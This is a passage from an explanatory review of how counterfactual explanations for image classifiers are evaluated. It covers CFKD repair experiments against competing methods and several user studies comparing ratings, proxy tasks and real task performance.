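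CFKD had four competitors, all of which need labels for the confounder. One was GroupDRO, and the other three work as follows:

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains the network's last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction that represents the confounder inside the network and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction and retrains the student with a penalty for being sensitive to it.

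The table gives average group accuracy in percent when the four competitors received correct labels. The last column is CFKD's gain, calculated from the accuracies.

| Set-up | Unrepaired | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | CFKD's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | **94.5** | 88.8 |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | **92.4** | 91.5 | 73.4 |
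| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | **79.6** | 58.1 |
| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | **86.6** | 67.0 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | **79.1** | 23.4 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | **87.2** | 46.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | **81.3** | 78.7 | 52.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | **81.8** | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 0.0 |
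| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | **83.9** | 41.5 |

CFKD came first in six set-ups and second in two. Its lead is less clear for the worst-classified group. On symmetric Camelyon17, accuracy in that group was 45.9% after CFKD and 68.7% after RR-ClArC. GroupDRO and P-ClArC also did better than CFKD there.

CFKD gained nothing on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, with some changing the cells and others the colour, and trying several other settings did not help. Without a pathologist's knowledge, they could not tell whether the images were realistic or whether the oracle had judged them correctly. A gain of zero shows that the loop failed, but not whether the explainer or some other part was responsible.

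The researchers also found that scarce data make it hard to choose the best version of a repaired model. Each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changed the average over four groups by 12.5 points. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings to tune, so some poor version is likely to classify those few images correctly by luck. On the follicles, where the groups were somewhat larger, the rule selected a P-ClArC version that scored 76.6% on the test set. An otherwise identical version that calculated the confounder's direction differently would have scored 81.1%.

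CFKD avoided this problem because Delzer and Bender selected its version by feedback accuracy. CFKD's lead may therefore come partly from a better selection rule. Delzer and Bender could have checked this by computing feedback accuracy for the students that the other methods repaired, since the measure requires only a student, an explainer and a teacher.

The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage. DFR normally uses images the student has not seen, but in most set-ups here it had to reuse 32 training images. The student usually classified these perfectly already, so there was little to learn from them. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images and came within 1.2 points of CFKD.

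Delzer and Bender's self-described reproducibility study is not an independent check on CFKD. Bender was lead author on the 2023 paper that introduced the method, and both researchers co-wrote the October 2025 paper. On the five set-ups the two studies share, CFKD's scores are identical to the decimal. The new evidence about CFKD comes from the four asymmetric set-ups, where its gain ranged from zero to 73%.

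### Would the same explainer expose an unsuspected fault?

The follicle case is the best evidence that counterfactuals can expose a fault nobody planted. The researchers did not know what the model relied on, and they got a testable answer from the altered images. But this is one success, and size is easy to see in a picture. The blond-hair case is weaker evidence because the link between hair colour and sex in CelebA was already a standard test of repair methods.

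An explainer that helps repair one planted fault won't reliably help repair another. In Bender and colleagues' October 2025 comparison, ACE repaired the tag classifier almost as well as SCE but had no gain on Square or Camelyon17, where the confounder covers much of the image. Even SCE, which did well on all three, failed when Delzer and Bender changed only how the hospitals were distributed across the two classes of Camelyon17.

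Delzer and Bender found two unplanned confounders in their data while trying to recover the planted ones with a program that groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. On Camelyon17, the program instead singled out a few images with a black bar across them, all from one hospital and all in the healthy class. On the blond-hair task, it often grouped the photographs by background colour.

They could not measure how well any method repaired these faults, because they had no labels for the bar or the background. An explainer that revealed the black bar would have been useful to a developer, but the gain would have reflected this only if the repair also reduced errors on the existing test set. That set was balanced by hospital and diagnosis, but not by whether images contained the bar.

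A fairer test of discovery would plant several kinds of fault, such as a small object, a colour cast and a difference in size, without telling the people who choose the explainer's settings. It would still cover only faults that the organisers had thought of. Each dataset in Delzer and Bender's study had just one planted confounder and two classes, so the study did not test how well CFKD handles interacting faults or more than two classes.

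### Uses that involve no repair

Many people want an explanation for a reason other than retraining a model. One such reason is recourse, which applies to more than loans. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) studies explanations for automated systems in smart homes. The researchers asked 17 participants whether they preferred a counterfactual explanation or one that gave the cause. A resident whose blinds lower unexpectedly wants to know what to change in the room, and there is no classifier to retrain.

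Counterfactuals can also teach people how to act. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), participants fed imaginary aliens and were told at intervals which choice of plants would have worked better. They learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. Repairing a model can require plausible images well past the point where the decision flips, so an explainer tuned for a high gain may be the wrong choice for teaching.

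Contesting a decision is another purpose separate from repairing the model. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and she already earns £46,000. She can tell from the explanation that the bank recorded her income incorrectly, which gives her good grounds for an appeal. The model may have no fault, in which case retraining it would achieve nothing.

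An explanation can also help people decide when to rely on a model, which researchers call calibrated trust. After CFKD, the symmetric smile classifier was still wrong on about one in five test images. Someone who sees that its counterfactuals now change the mouth might think the classifier is reliable and accept too many of its answers. The gain measures how the repair changes the classifier's errors, but not how often a person follows its wrong answers or rejects its right ones.

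Finally, a scientist may want to know how a good model reaches its decisions. If the student relies only on the correct feature, a faithful explainer will produce true counterfactuals, which recent versions of CFKD discard. The student then gets no new training images, and its gain is about zero, the same as for an explainer that found nothing. For a student with no errors, the gain is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The experiments at zero correlation showed that CFKD can still improve an imperfect student that has no planted fault, but that improvement does not measure how well the explanations describe the student.

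## What do studies with real people measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers have to test explanations on people, because whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision or judge when a model is reliable depends partly on the person. But Keane and colleagues found user studies in only 36 of the 117 papers they reviewed in 2021. Many of these studies compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, which doesn't show whether one explainer is better than another. Of 100 papers that proposed an explainer, only seven compared it with another explainer in a user study.

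Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any user evaluation, citing a 2023 paper. The 2021 review put that share at 21% in one passage and at 25 out of 100 in another. Its figure for comparative studies was 7 out of 100, so the newer figure may be a misquotation rather than a sign that researchers now test less.

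### Ratings, proxy tasks and real tasks

Researchers who do run user studies measure three different things. The table applies them to the smile classifier that depends on a copyright tag.

| Measure | What participants do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how satisfying, useful or trustworthy they find the explanation | People like it, or feel that they understand |
| Proxy task | Predict whether the classifier will label a new photograph "smiling" | People have learned something about the classifier's behaviour |
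| Real task | Find the classifier's fault, or decide when to overrule it | The explanation helps these people with this job |

Ratings are easy to collect, and only the participants can say whether an explanation confused them. But a higher rating doesn't always mean a better explanation. An explanation that makes the tag's role obvious should lower people's trust in this classifier, so an explainer that raised their trust would have failed.

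The result of a proxy task depends heavily on the test images. Suppose the classifier responds only to the tag, and a participant wrongly believes that it responds to the mouth. She will correctly predict 98% of its answers on poisoned photographs, but only 50% on a set with equal numbers from all four groups. A researcher who tested her on ordinary held-out images would conclude that she understood the classifier.

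Being good at predicting a model's output may not help people with other tasks. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants easily predicted the output of a simple, transparent model, but this did not enable them to spot its mistakes.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the three kinds of measure in two online experiments and one in-person think-aloud study. How explanations performed on a proxy task did not predict how they performed when people made actual decisions with an AI's help, and people's ratings during those decisions did not predict how well they decided. The same caution applies to in-the-loop gain, because it uses a second network in place of a person.

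### ACTER: higher ratings without better performance

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by receiving rewards for good outcomes. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) built *ACTER*, an explainer for such agents, and tested it on one that drives a simulated car on a motorway. After a crash, ACTER takes the agent's last five actions and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided the crash, for example by slowing down one step earlier. It favours sequences that change few actions and would still work if the other cars behaved differently. ACTER did well on computed scores, finding an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes, while the best of five simpler methods found one for 53%.

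Gajcin and Dusparic then recruited 60 people online and split them into two groups. One group saw ACTER's counterfactuals, which name the action to change and what the agent should have done instead. The other group saw only which action was to blame. Everyone studied ten crashes with explanations, then saw ten new crashes without them. For each new crash, they had to identify the action to change and say how to prevent the crash. The researchers discarded one of the test questions because of a display error.

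The percentages they report fit two groups of 30 people, with 270 answers per group.

| Result on the new crashes | Saw counterfactuals | Saw only the action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% (115 answers) | 42.22% (114 answers) |
| Prevented the crash | 17.03% (46 answers) | 18.5% (50 answers) |

The counterfactuals made no significant difference to either score. But people who saw them rated their explanations significantly more useful, detailed and actionable on a five-point scale, and felt significantly more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, because people may rely on a system they don't understand.

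The evidence for the improvement in ratings is itself fairly weak. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they had predicted. The p-values, which are the probabilities of chance alone producing a difference at least this large, were 0.0085 for "detailed", 0.0342 for confidence, 0.0348 for "useful" and 0.0465 for "actionable". A two-tailed test would roughly double these, leaving only "detailed" below the usual limit of 0.05. The counterfactuals did contain more detail, so that rating may simply be accurate. The differences in satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness were not significant even on the one-tailed test. The strictest common correction for testing eight ratings would lower the limit to about 0.006, which none of them would meet.

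So ACTER is better evidence that counterfactuals failed to improve performance than that people strongly preferred them. Even the first finding is limited, because a study of 60 people can miss a small benefit, and without a third group that saw no explanations, we can't tell whether either kind taught people anything. Participants also had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, whereas a developer investigating a crash would have its counterfactual in front of her, as the teacher does in CFKD. The participants were not experts, and Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that people who know reinforcement learning might benefit more.

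### Alien Zoo: when do ratings follow performance?

Counterfactuals clearly helped in another set of experiments. Ulrike Kuhl and her colleagues at Bielefeld University designed a game called Alien Zoo, in which the player feeds a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model predicts from this diet how much the pack will grow or shrink. After every second round, players see their last two choices. Some also see a counterfactual for each, a diet that would have produced a better result. Because nobody has experience feeding aliens, no player starts with an advantage from prior knowledge.

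*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* reports two experiments that compared players who saw counterfactuals with players who saw no explanation. In the first, a player's pack of aliens grew with the number of leaves from plant 2 in its diet, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves from plant 4 and at least four from plant 5. Among the 39 players analysed, none of those without counterfactuals had a pack above the minimum of two aliens by the last round, while the other group's packs grew. The second experiment, with 43 players, dropped the condition on plant 5. Some players succeeded without counterfactuals, but those who saw them did better from the fifth round onwards.

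*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* compared two kinds of counterfactual. One group of players saw the diet closest to their own choice that would have done better. The other group saw only "plausible" diets, which occurred in the model's training data and were often further from the player's choice. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer expected the plausible diets to help more, but the players who saw the closest ones ended up with larger packs.

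The table shows group averages, with the group named first in each row given first.

| Comparison | Larger packs | Rating for helpfulness | Relevant plants judged correctly, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual or none, three-plant rule | Counterfactual | 3.7 and 1.8 | 3.0 and 1.9 |
| Counterfactual or none, two-plant rule | Counterfactual | 4.7 and 3.7 | 3.2 and 3.0 |
| Closest or plausible counterfactual | Closest | 3.7 and 3.6 | 2.9 and 3.2 |

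The ratings match the game results in the first two rows but not in the last, where the two groups gave almost the same ratings even though one played better. Each player saw only one kind of counterfactual, so players could probably tell whether the advice was useful, but not whether another kind would have been more useful. That is a serious weakness if the study is meant to help choose between explainers, which is also the purpose of in-the-loop gain.

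Players can also do well in this game without understanding it, because a counterfactual is a better diet that they can copy without working out why it is better. In the two-plant experiment, players with counterfactuals had larger packs but were not significantly better at saying which plants mattered. The researchers point out that this score was rather crude. It was an average over five plants, which hid the fact that every player who had seen counterfactuals knew that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of the others. In the comparison of closest and plausible diets, the group with the smaller packs was slightly better at naming the relevant plants, although this difference could be due to chance.

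The advantage of the closest counterfactuals also needs some caution, because it was significant only in the last two rounds and the researchers analysed just 74 of their 100 players. They excluded 12 people for giving only positive or only negative answers in the survey. This is a common way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some with strong opinions, which would make the two groups' ratings look more alike.

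Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, adapted the game to compare two explainers, UFCE and DiCE, both of which let users influence the changes they propose. Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment, including 24 who received no explanations. UFCE improved game performance, satisfaction and trust, and its users followed the suggestions more often than DiCE's users did. Ratings can therefore agree with performance when explainers are compared. Suffian had also developed UFCE, so the study has the same conflict of interest as the Berlin group's tests of SCE. People may have followed UFCE's suggestions more often because they understood them better, or merely because they trusted them more.

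### Two studies from 2026

Röber and colleagues measured performance on a real task and on a proxy task in the same study. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI model. One group received only the model's predictions. A second group also saw scores for how much each feature, such as the size of the garden, had contributed to the prediction. The other two groups saw counterfactuals that described a house the model would value at €50,000 less. One of these groups saw point counterfactuals, which give exact values, such as a living area of 95 square metres, and the other saw interval counterfactuals, which give ranges, such as 90 to 100.

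In the real task, participants estimated a house's true price after seeing the model's prediction and any explanation they were given. People with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people with no explanation. The improvement for point counterfactuals was smaller and not quite significant (p = 0.079). In the proxy task, participants guessed what the model would predict for new houses, and no kind of explanation made a significant difference. A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have missed the benefit of interval counterfactuals.

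In the study by Röber and colleagues, only intervals helped significantly more than giving no explanation, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The data therefore don't support their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. The point counterfactuals may have helped nearly as much and just missed the threshold for significance.

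The researchers also measured trust through behaviour instead of a questionnaire. For each of 30 further houses, participants chose whether to set the price themselves or let the model do it, and a higher total score improved their chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than people who had seen no explanations, but not when three of the ten facts about the house were hidden. Relying on the model was usually sensible, since people made larger errors on their own. But every participant worked with the same reasonably accurate model, so the study couldn't test whether explanations help people rely on a model only when it is accurate. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that such a test would have to include a bad model.

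*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn more if they can steer the explainer. In the study, 64 students in a Karlsruhe laboratory spent half an hour studying a model with five input features, labelled only A to E. Three features determined the model's answer. Students could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings, and another used settings that the system varied at random. The third group had sliders to make the explainer more or less likely to change a given feature, or to exclude the feature altogether.

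| Average score | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The two groups understood the model about equally well, but the students with fixed settings rated their own understanding significantly higher than those with sliders did. If Kölmel and colleagues had only asked students how well they understood the model, they would have recommended fixed settings for the wrong reason. They suggest that the students with fixed settings may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they overestimated how well they understood a complex system. Most students did well on the test, which could have hidden a real difference between the groups. The researchers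 also think the model may have been too simple for control over the settings to matter.

The sliders did change how people worked. Students who had them explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but were also more frustrated. A simulated study would not have detected this frustration, because an oracle doesn't get frustrated.

### Do ratings reward the explanation people expect?

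As described earlier, Bender and colleagues object to ratings because people may prefer an explanation that confirms what they already believe. With the tag classifier, this preference could reward a misleading explainer. Suppose an explainer straightens the mouth and also fades the tag very slightly, and only the change to the tag flips the decision. People will probably notice the mouth and prefer this explainer, which hides the fault, to one that fades only the tag.

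This is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce. The closest evidence is a 2020 study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Keane and colleagues cite. It found that people can be misled into trusting a model more if its explanations leave out sensitive features such as gender and race. This fits the argument, because omitting the uncomfortable feature hid the problem and made a better impression. But the explanations were not counterfactual, and the study measured trust in the model, not ratings of the explanations. A person might distrust a model because of an explanation and still rate the explanation as excellent.

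Kölmel and colleagues note that if a model behaves as people expect, researchers can't easily tell whether participants understood it or merely had their expectations met. If it behaves otherwise, people may judge it harshly. Kölmel and colleagues therefore used features with no meaning. Their study avoids the effect of expectations but can't measure it, and the same is true of Alien Zoo.

In those two sets of experiments, ratings failed to match performance even though people had no expectations to confirm. Expectation therefore can't be the only problem with ratings, and researchers wouldn't fix them just by choosing unfamiliar subjects.

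The wording of the question probably matters too. Someone asked which explanation "makes sense" may well choose the mouth, while a developer asked which one would help her find a fault could choose the tag because it surprises her. Bender and colleagues' argument is strongest for general questions about satisfaction and for participants who have no reason to suspect a fault.

Researchers could test the argument with the tag classifier. Some participants would rate counterfactuals that obviously change the mouth, and the others would rate counterfactuals that fade the tag. Each participant would then predict the classifier's answers for photographs from all four groups. If Bender and colleagues are right, participants who saw the mouth changes should give higher ratings but predict only about half of the answers correctly, while those who saw the faded tags should predict nearly all of them.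 Repeating the test with the repaired classifier, which does use the mouth, would show whether people give lower ratings to any explanation that involves a tag or respond only to accuracy. None of the studies described here included such a test.

### What a simulated user leaves out

An explanation can help a person only if they notice the relevant change. Fading a tag from 60% to 45% opacity may flip the student's decision, and the picture can contribute to a high gain even if no human viewer would notice the difference.

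People also have to interpret what they notice. A developer may see that the tag has faded and mistake this for a flaw in the generated picture. Or she may understand that the tag matters but not know whether its presence or its opacity is responsible. This makes no difference to an oracle in CFKD, because it only judges each image and never has to say what is wrong with the student. A developer would often need to know what is wrong to collect better data or warn the model's users.

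Finally, people have to act on what they have understood. In the ACTER study, participants found the explanations actionable but could prevent fewer than one in five of the new crashes. Only a study that measures people's performance as well as their opinions can reveal this kind of gap.

Alien Zoo and the house-price study show that researchers can test explanations with real users without relying on ratings. For image explainers, researchers could ask people to name the confounder, or could calculate the gain from people's judgements. There is little evidence so far about how that would turn out, because none of these studies used altered photographs, and most treated the model as a source of good advice rather than something with a fault to find.

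Studies with real people can be quick and inexpensive when anyone can do the task, such as judging whether a face is smiling. The comparison of closest and plausible diets paid each player $4 and the ten best another $2, or about $420 for 100 people. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* collected data from 90 players in five days for its two experiments. SCE also needs many hours of computing time, so paying people might not be the largest expense in an evaluation. Judging tissue samples would require pathologists, whose time costs far more.

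## Can people do what the oracle does?

The Berlin group has twice replaced the oracle in CFKD with a person and compared the results. In 2023, Bender and colleagues did this on the blond-hair task in which brightness matched hair colour in every training image. The oracle, a human teacher and a cluster-based teacher all led to similar results.

Bender and colleagues also included a human teacher in their October 2025 comparison of teachers on Square, where the correlation was 0.6. Like the mask-based teacher, the human improved the student after a single round, but less than the oracle did.

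Neither paper says how many people acted as the human teacher or who they were. Both describe the teacher in the singular, and the researchers judged the rat follicles themselves, so one of them may have been the teacher here too. Someone who knows that brightness is the planted confounder is not a typical user. Both tasks are also much easier than judging tissue images, since almost anyone can tell whether hair is blond or a square is bright.

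Each comparison also used only one explainer, so we can't tell whether people and the oracle would rank explainers in the same order, which is the most important question for in-the-loop gain. A researcher could test this with fairly little work. One person could judge 200 counterfactuals from each of the four explainers, or 800 pairs of images, in a little over two hours at ten seconds per pair. The researcher would then retrain the student on each explainer's images, once with the person's judgements and once with the oracle's, and compare the two rankings.

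### Labelling a picture and finding a fault

A teacher in CFKD only has to decide whether the altered picture still belongs to its original class. For one of the brightness-shifted faces, Bender and colleagues concede that the explainer's change is not obvious, either before or after the repair. A human teacher could still do about as well as the oracle on this dataset, because judging the hair does not require noticing the brightness.

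Like the oracle, a person would let adversarial examples into the training data, because the woman in the altered picture is plainly still smiling. So a high gain with a human teacher would not prove that the teacher had learned anything about the student.

People and oracles are more likely to disagree about small changes to the class-defining feature. Suppose an explainer straightens the woman's mouth slightly. An oracle that detects the change may output "not smiling" and discard the picture, while a person still sees a smile and adds the picture to the training data. It may be unclear which is right, but the student will get different training data depending on which one judges the picture.

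Human teachers, unlike an oracle, also get tired. With the 2023 settings for fully poisoned faces, a human teacher could have to judge 6,000 pairs, which would take nearly 17 hours at ten seconds each. Bender and colleagues do not report how many pairs their human teacher judged, or whether the judgements became less accurate over time.

A developer looking for an unknown fault has a harder job than either kind of teacher. She has to notice a change, see that it recurs across many pictures, name it, and decide that the model should not depend on it. The cluster-based teacher comes closest to this because the expert looks at many similar changes together, but the software has to group them well. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, a program that clusters heatmaps, to find the groups of images that several repair methods need. It worked poorly when the features were complex or some groups were very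 small.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

Recent versions of CFKD add a counterfactual only if the teacher judges it false, and they keep its original label. Under this rule, the effect of a teacher's mistakes depends on how far the repair has progressed.

Suppose an explainer makes 500 counterfactuals per round, and the teacher correctly judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Early on, the student relies mainly on the tag, so 400 counterfactuals are false and 100 are true. Later, the student relies mainly on the mouth, and only 50 are false.

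| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| False counterfactuals | 400 | 50 |
| True counterfactuals | 100 | 450 |
| False ones that the teacher adds, with the right label | 360 | 45 |
| True ones that the teacher adds, with the wrong label | 10 | 45 |
| All images added | 370 | 90 |
| Share with the wrong label | 3% | 50% |

The teacher is equally careful in both rounds, but half of the images added in the later round have the wrong label. In general, with teacher accuracy a, F false counterfactuals and T true ones:

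share mislabelled = (1 − a)·T / [(1 − a)·T + a·F]

As the student improves, T grows and F shrinks, so the share rises. The wrong labels also train the student to classify a face whose smile has disappeared as "smiling", although it had just started to classify such faces correctly. A perfect oracle would add 400 images in the early round and 50 in the later one, all with the right label, so an experiment with such an oracle would not reveal the problem.

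Bender and colleagues claim that CFKD tolerates a teacher's errors about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. This is reasonable for their original algorithm, which added true counterfactuals as well as false ones. It would have added all 500 images in each round, 50 of them with wrong labels. The newer rule loses this protection because it discards the images that the teacher correctly recognises as true.

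The damage is limited if the images from earlier rounds stay in the training data. Over the two rounds in the example, the teacher adds 460 images, of which 55, or 12%, have the wrong label. Including the original photographs lowers that share further. Stopping after one round, as Delzer and Bender did, avoids most of the problem. A second teacher would also help, but would double the work. If both teachers were 90% accurate, made independent mistakes, and had to agree before adding an image, the later round would add about 45 images, of which four or five would have the wrong label.

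Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true, is less sensitive to these errors. In the example, it would rise from 26% to 82% while the true share rose from 20% to 90%, so it would still show the student's improvement but understate it.

Teacher errors could explain part of the oracle's lead over the human teacher on Square. The Square student probably relied partly on the correct feature from the start, so many counterfactuals would have been true and a careless click would often have added a wrong label. But Bender and colleagues do not report how often the human teacher was wrong. Real oracles also make mistakes. The one for blond hair was 91% accurate on ordinary photographs, about the same as the teacher in this example.

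### Crowd workers who repaired a text classifier

Researchers had measured the results of people repairing models long before anyone proposed in-the-loop gain. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a method that explains a prediction about a text by listing the words that influenced it most. They tested it on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism.

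The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out messages from the same source, but on only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. It relied on accidental features of the messages, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts; 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class. The web pages served the same purpose as unpoisoned test data in CFKD.

The researchers recruited crowd workers who were not machine learning experts and did not know the web pages existed. Each worker saw explanations for ten messages, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. Ten people did this in the first round, and the researchers trained a new classifier on each person's choices. Five new people then worked on each of these classifiers, which produced 50 new classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

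The workers' deletions improved accuracy on the web pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so producing a final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. They removed about 200 words on average, and 174 of those were chosen by at least half of the workers.

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared explaining randomly chosen messages with explaining a set chosen to cover as many of the classifier's important words as possible. With the second method, people deleted more words (200 instead of 157) and produced better classifiers. Like in-the-loop gain, the experiment ranked two ways of explaining a model by how well the repaired model performed, but it used real people instead of an oracle.

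The experiment had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed. A person reading the messages might have crossed out the header words anyway. For comparison, the researchers used a version of the classifier from which someone had manually removed many of the misleading features. It reached 69.0% on the web pages, which would be a gain of 27% and gives some idea of what deletion alone can do.

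### Finding a fault without a hint

The crowd workers knew they were supposed to remove unsuitable words, but in another experiment in the same paper, people had to find the fault themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, so that it would tell wolves from huskies by the snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Then they showed the same pictures again with explanations that highlighted the important regions.

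Before seeing the explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and only 3 trusted the classifier. This is a large change, but every student saw the pictures and answered the questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on the second look without any explanation.

A later, larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), was less encouraging. The researchers asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some dependent on a planted confounder. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and gave the other no hint. Participants then rated how likely they were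 to recommend using the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

They saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three explanations: a heatmap, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
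|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they were given a hint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are of little use for finding a fault that the user doesn't already suspect.

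The rating results are less negative than this conclusion suggests. Even without a hint, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether somebody found a fault. In pilot tests for another study, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found that people would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

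*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious correlations after all. It proposes a score for comparing types of explainers on this task. Such a score can show that an explanation contains evidence of a fault, but a separate test is needed to show whether people notice that evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which could have an advantage over heatmaps. A user can find a tag with a heatmap only by picking an image that contains the tag. A counterfactual explainer can add a tag to a photograph that has none, so the user doesn't need to know which images to inspect.

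### Counterfactuals against a grid of ordinary images

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether people can use counterfactual images to find a model's biases. They generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal made of blocks, which differ in leg position, and planted two biases. Colour helped to predict the class when the legs were ambiguous, while block shape was correlated with the class but added no information in those cases. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

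The researchers used an invertible network as their classifier, which can run backwards to turn its internal numbers into a picture. They could therefore move those numbers towards the other class and display the result without a separate generative model, which might distort the explanation.

The researchers assigned 240 people with academic degrees to one of three groups and analysed the answers of 192. The first group saw counterfactuals, shown as rows of images that changed gradually from one class to the other. The second saw concepts, shown as groups of images with highlighted regions. The third saw only a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by how confidently the classifier assigned them to each class. Participants judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

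| Feature | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Image grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.441). But they did help people find the colour bias, which was the harder of the two biases to see in the pictures. This effect was significant (p = 0.033), although the researchers had not planned to test for it. A developer who wants to find a confounder might care more about this result than about the average.

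Counterfactuals did not have this advantage for the background, which they changed slightly even though it was irrelevant. To measure the change, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to predict the features from a picture. On that network's scale, the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for the legs.

The network could reliably measure the change in the background, but people disagreed about whether there was one. In their written answers, 29 participants said they saw no change. Another 21 saw one, and 12 of those 21 wrongly concluded that the background mattered. Here, overlooking a small change led to the right answer, but in other cases the small change could be the fault itself.

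People also struggled with inconsistent evidence. Many expected a relevant feature to match the class in every picture, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

Even this study gave participants more help than a developer would have, since it listed the five features for them. But its classifier relied mainly on the correct feature, the legs. Changing the legs reversed 42% of its decisions, while changing the animal's colour reversed only 7%. The students in most CFKD experiments depend much more heavily on their confounder, which should make it easier to spot.

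Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one new type of explanation with their image grid would cost about £1,400.

### Six people and a language model

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) measured a repair of image classifiers by real users. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", then uses only these scores to choose a class. In Waterbirds, one of the paper's datasets, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the confounder is the background.

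Six people looked through the models' concepts and marked those that seemed spurious. The researchers' repair method, CBDebug, scores every training image for the marked concepts and gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern. It also mixes pictures of the marked concepts into images that follow the pattern, without changing those images' labels.

The tests covered two types of model on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. Accuracy in the worst group improved by 5 to 26 percentage points in all four cases. The gains calculated from average group accuracy were 28% and 18% on Waterbirds and about 7% for both models on MetaShift.

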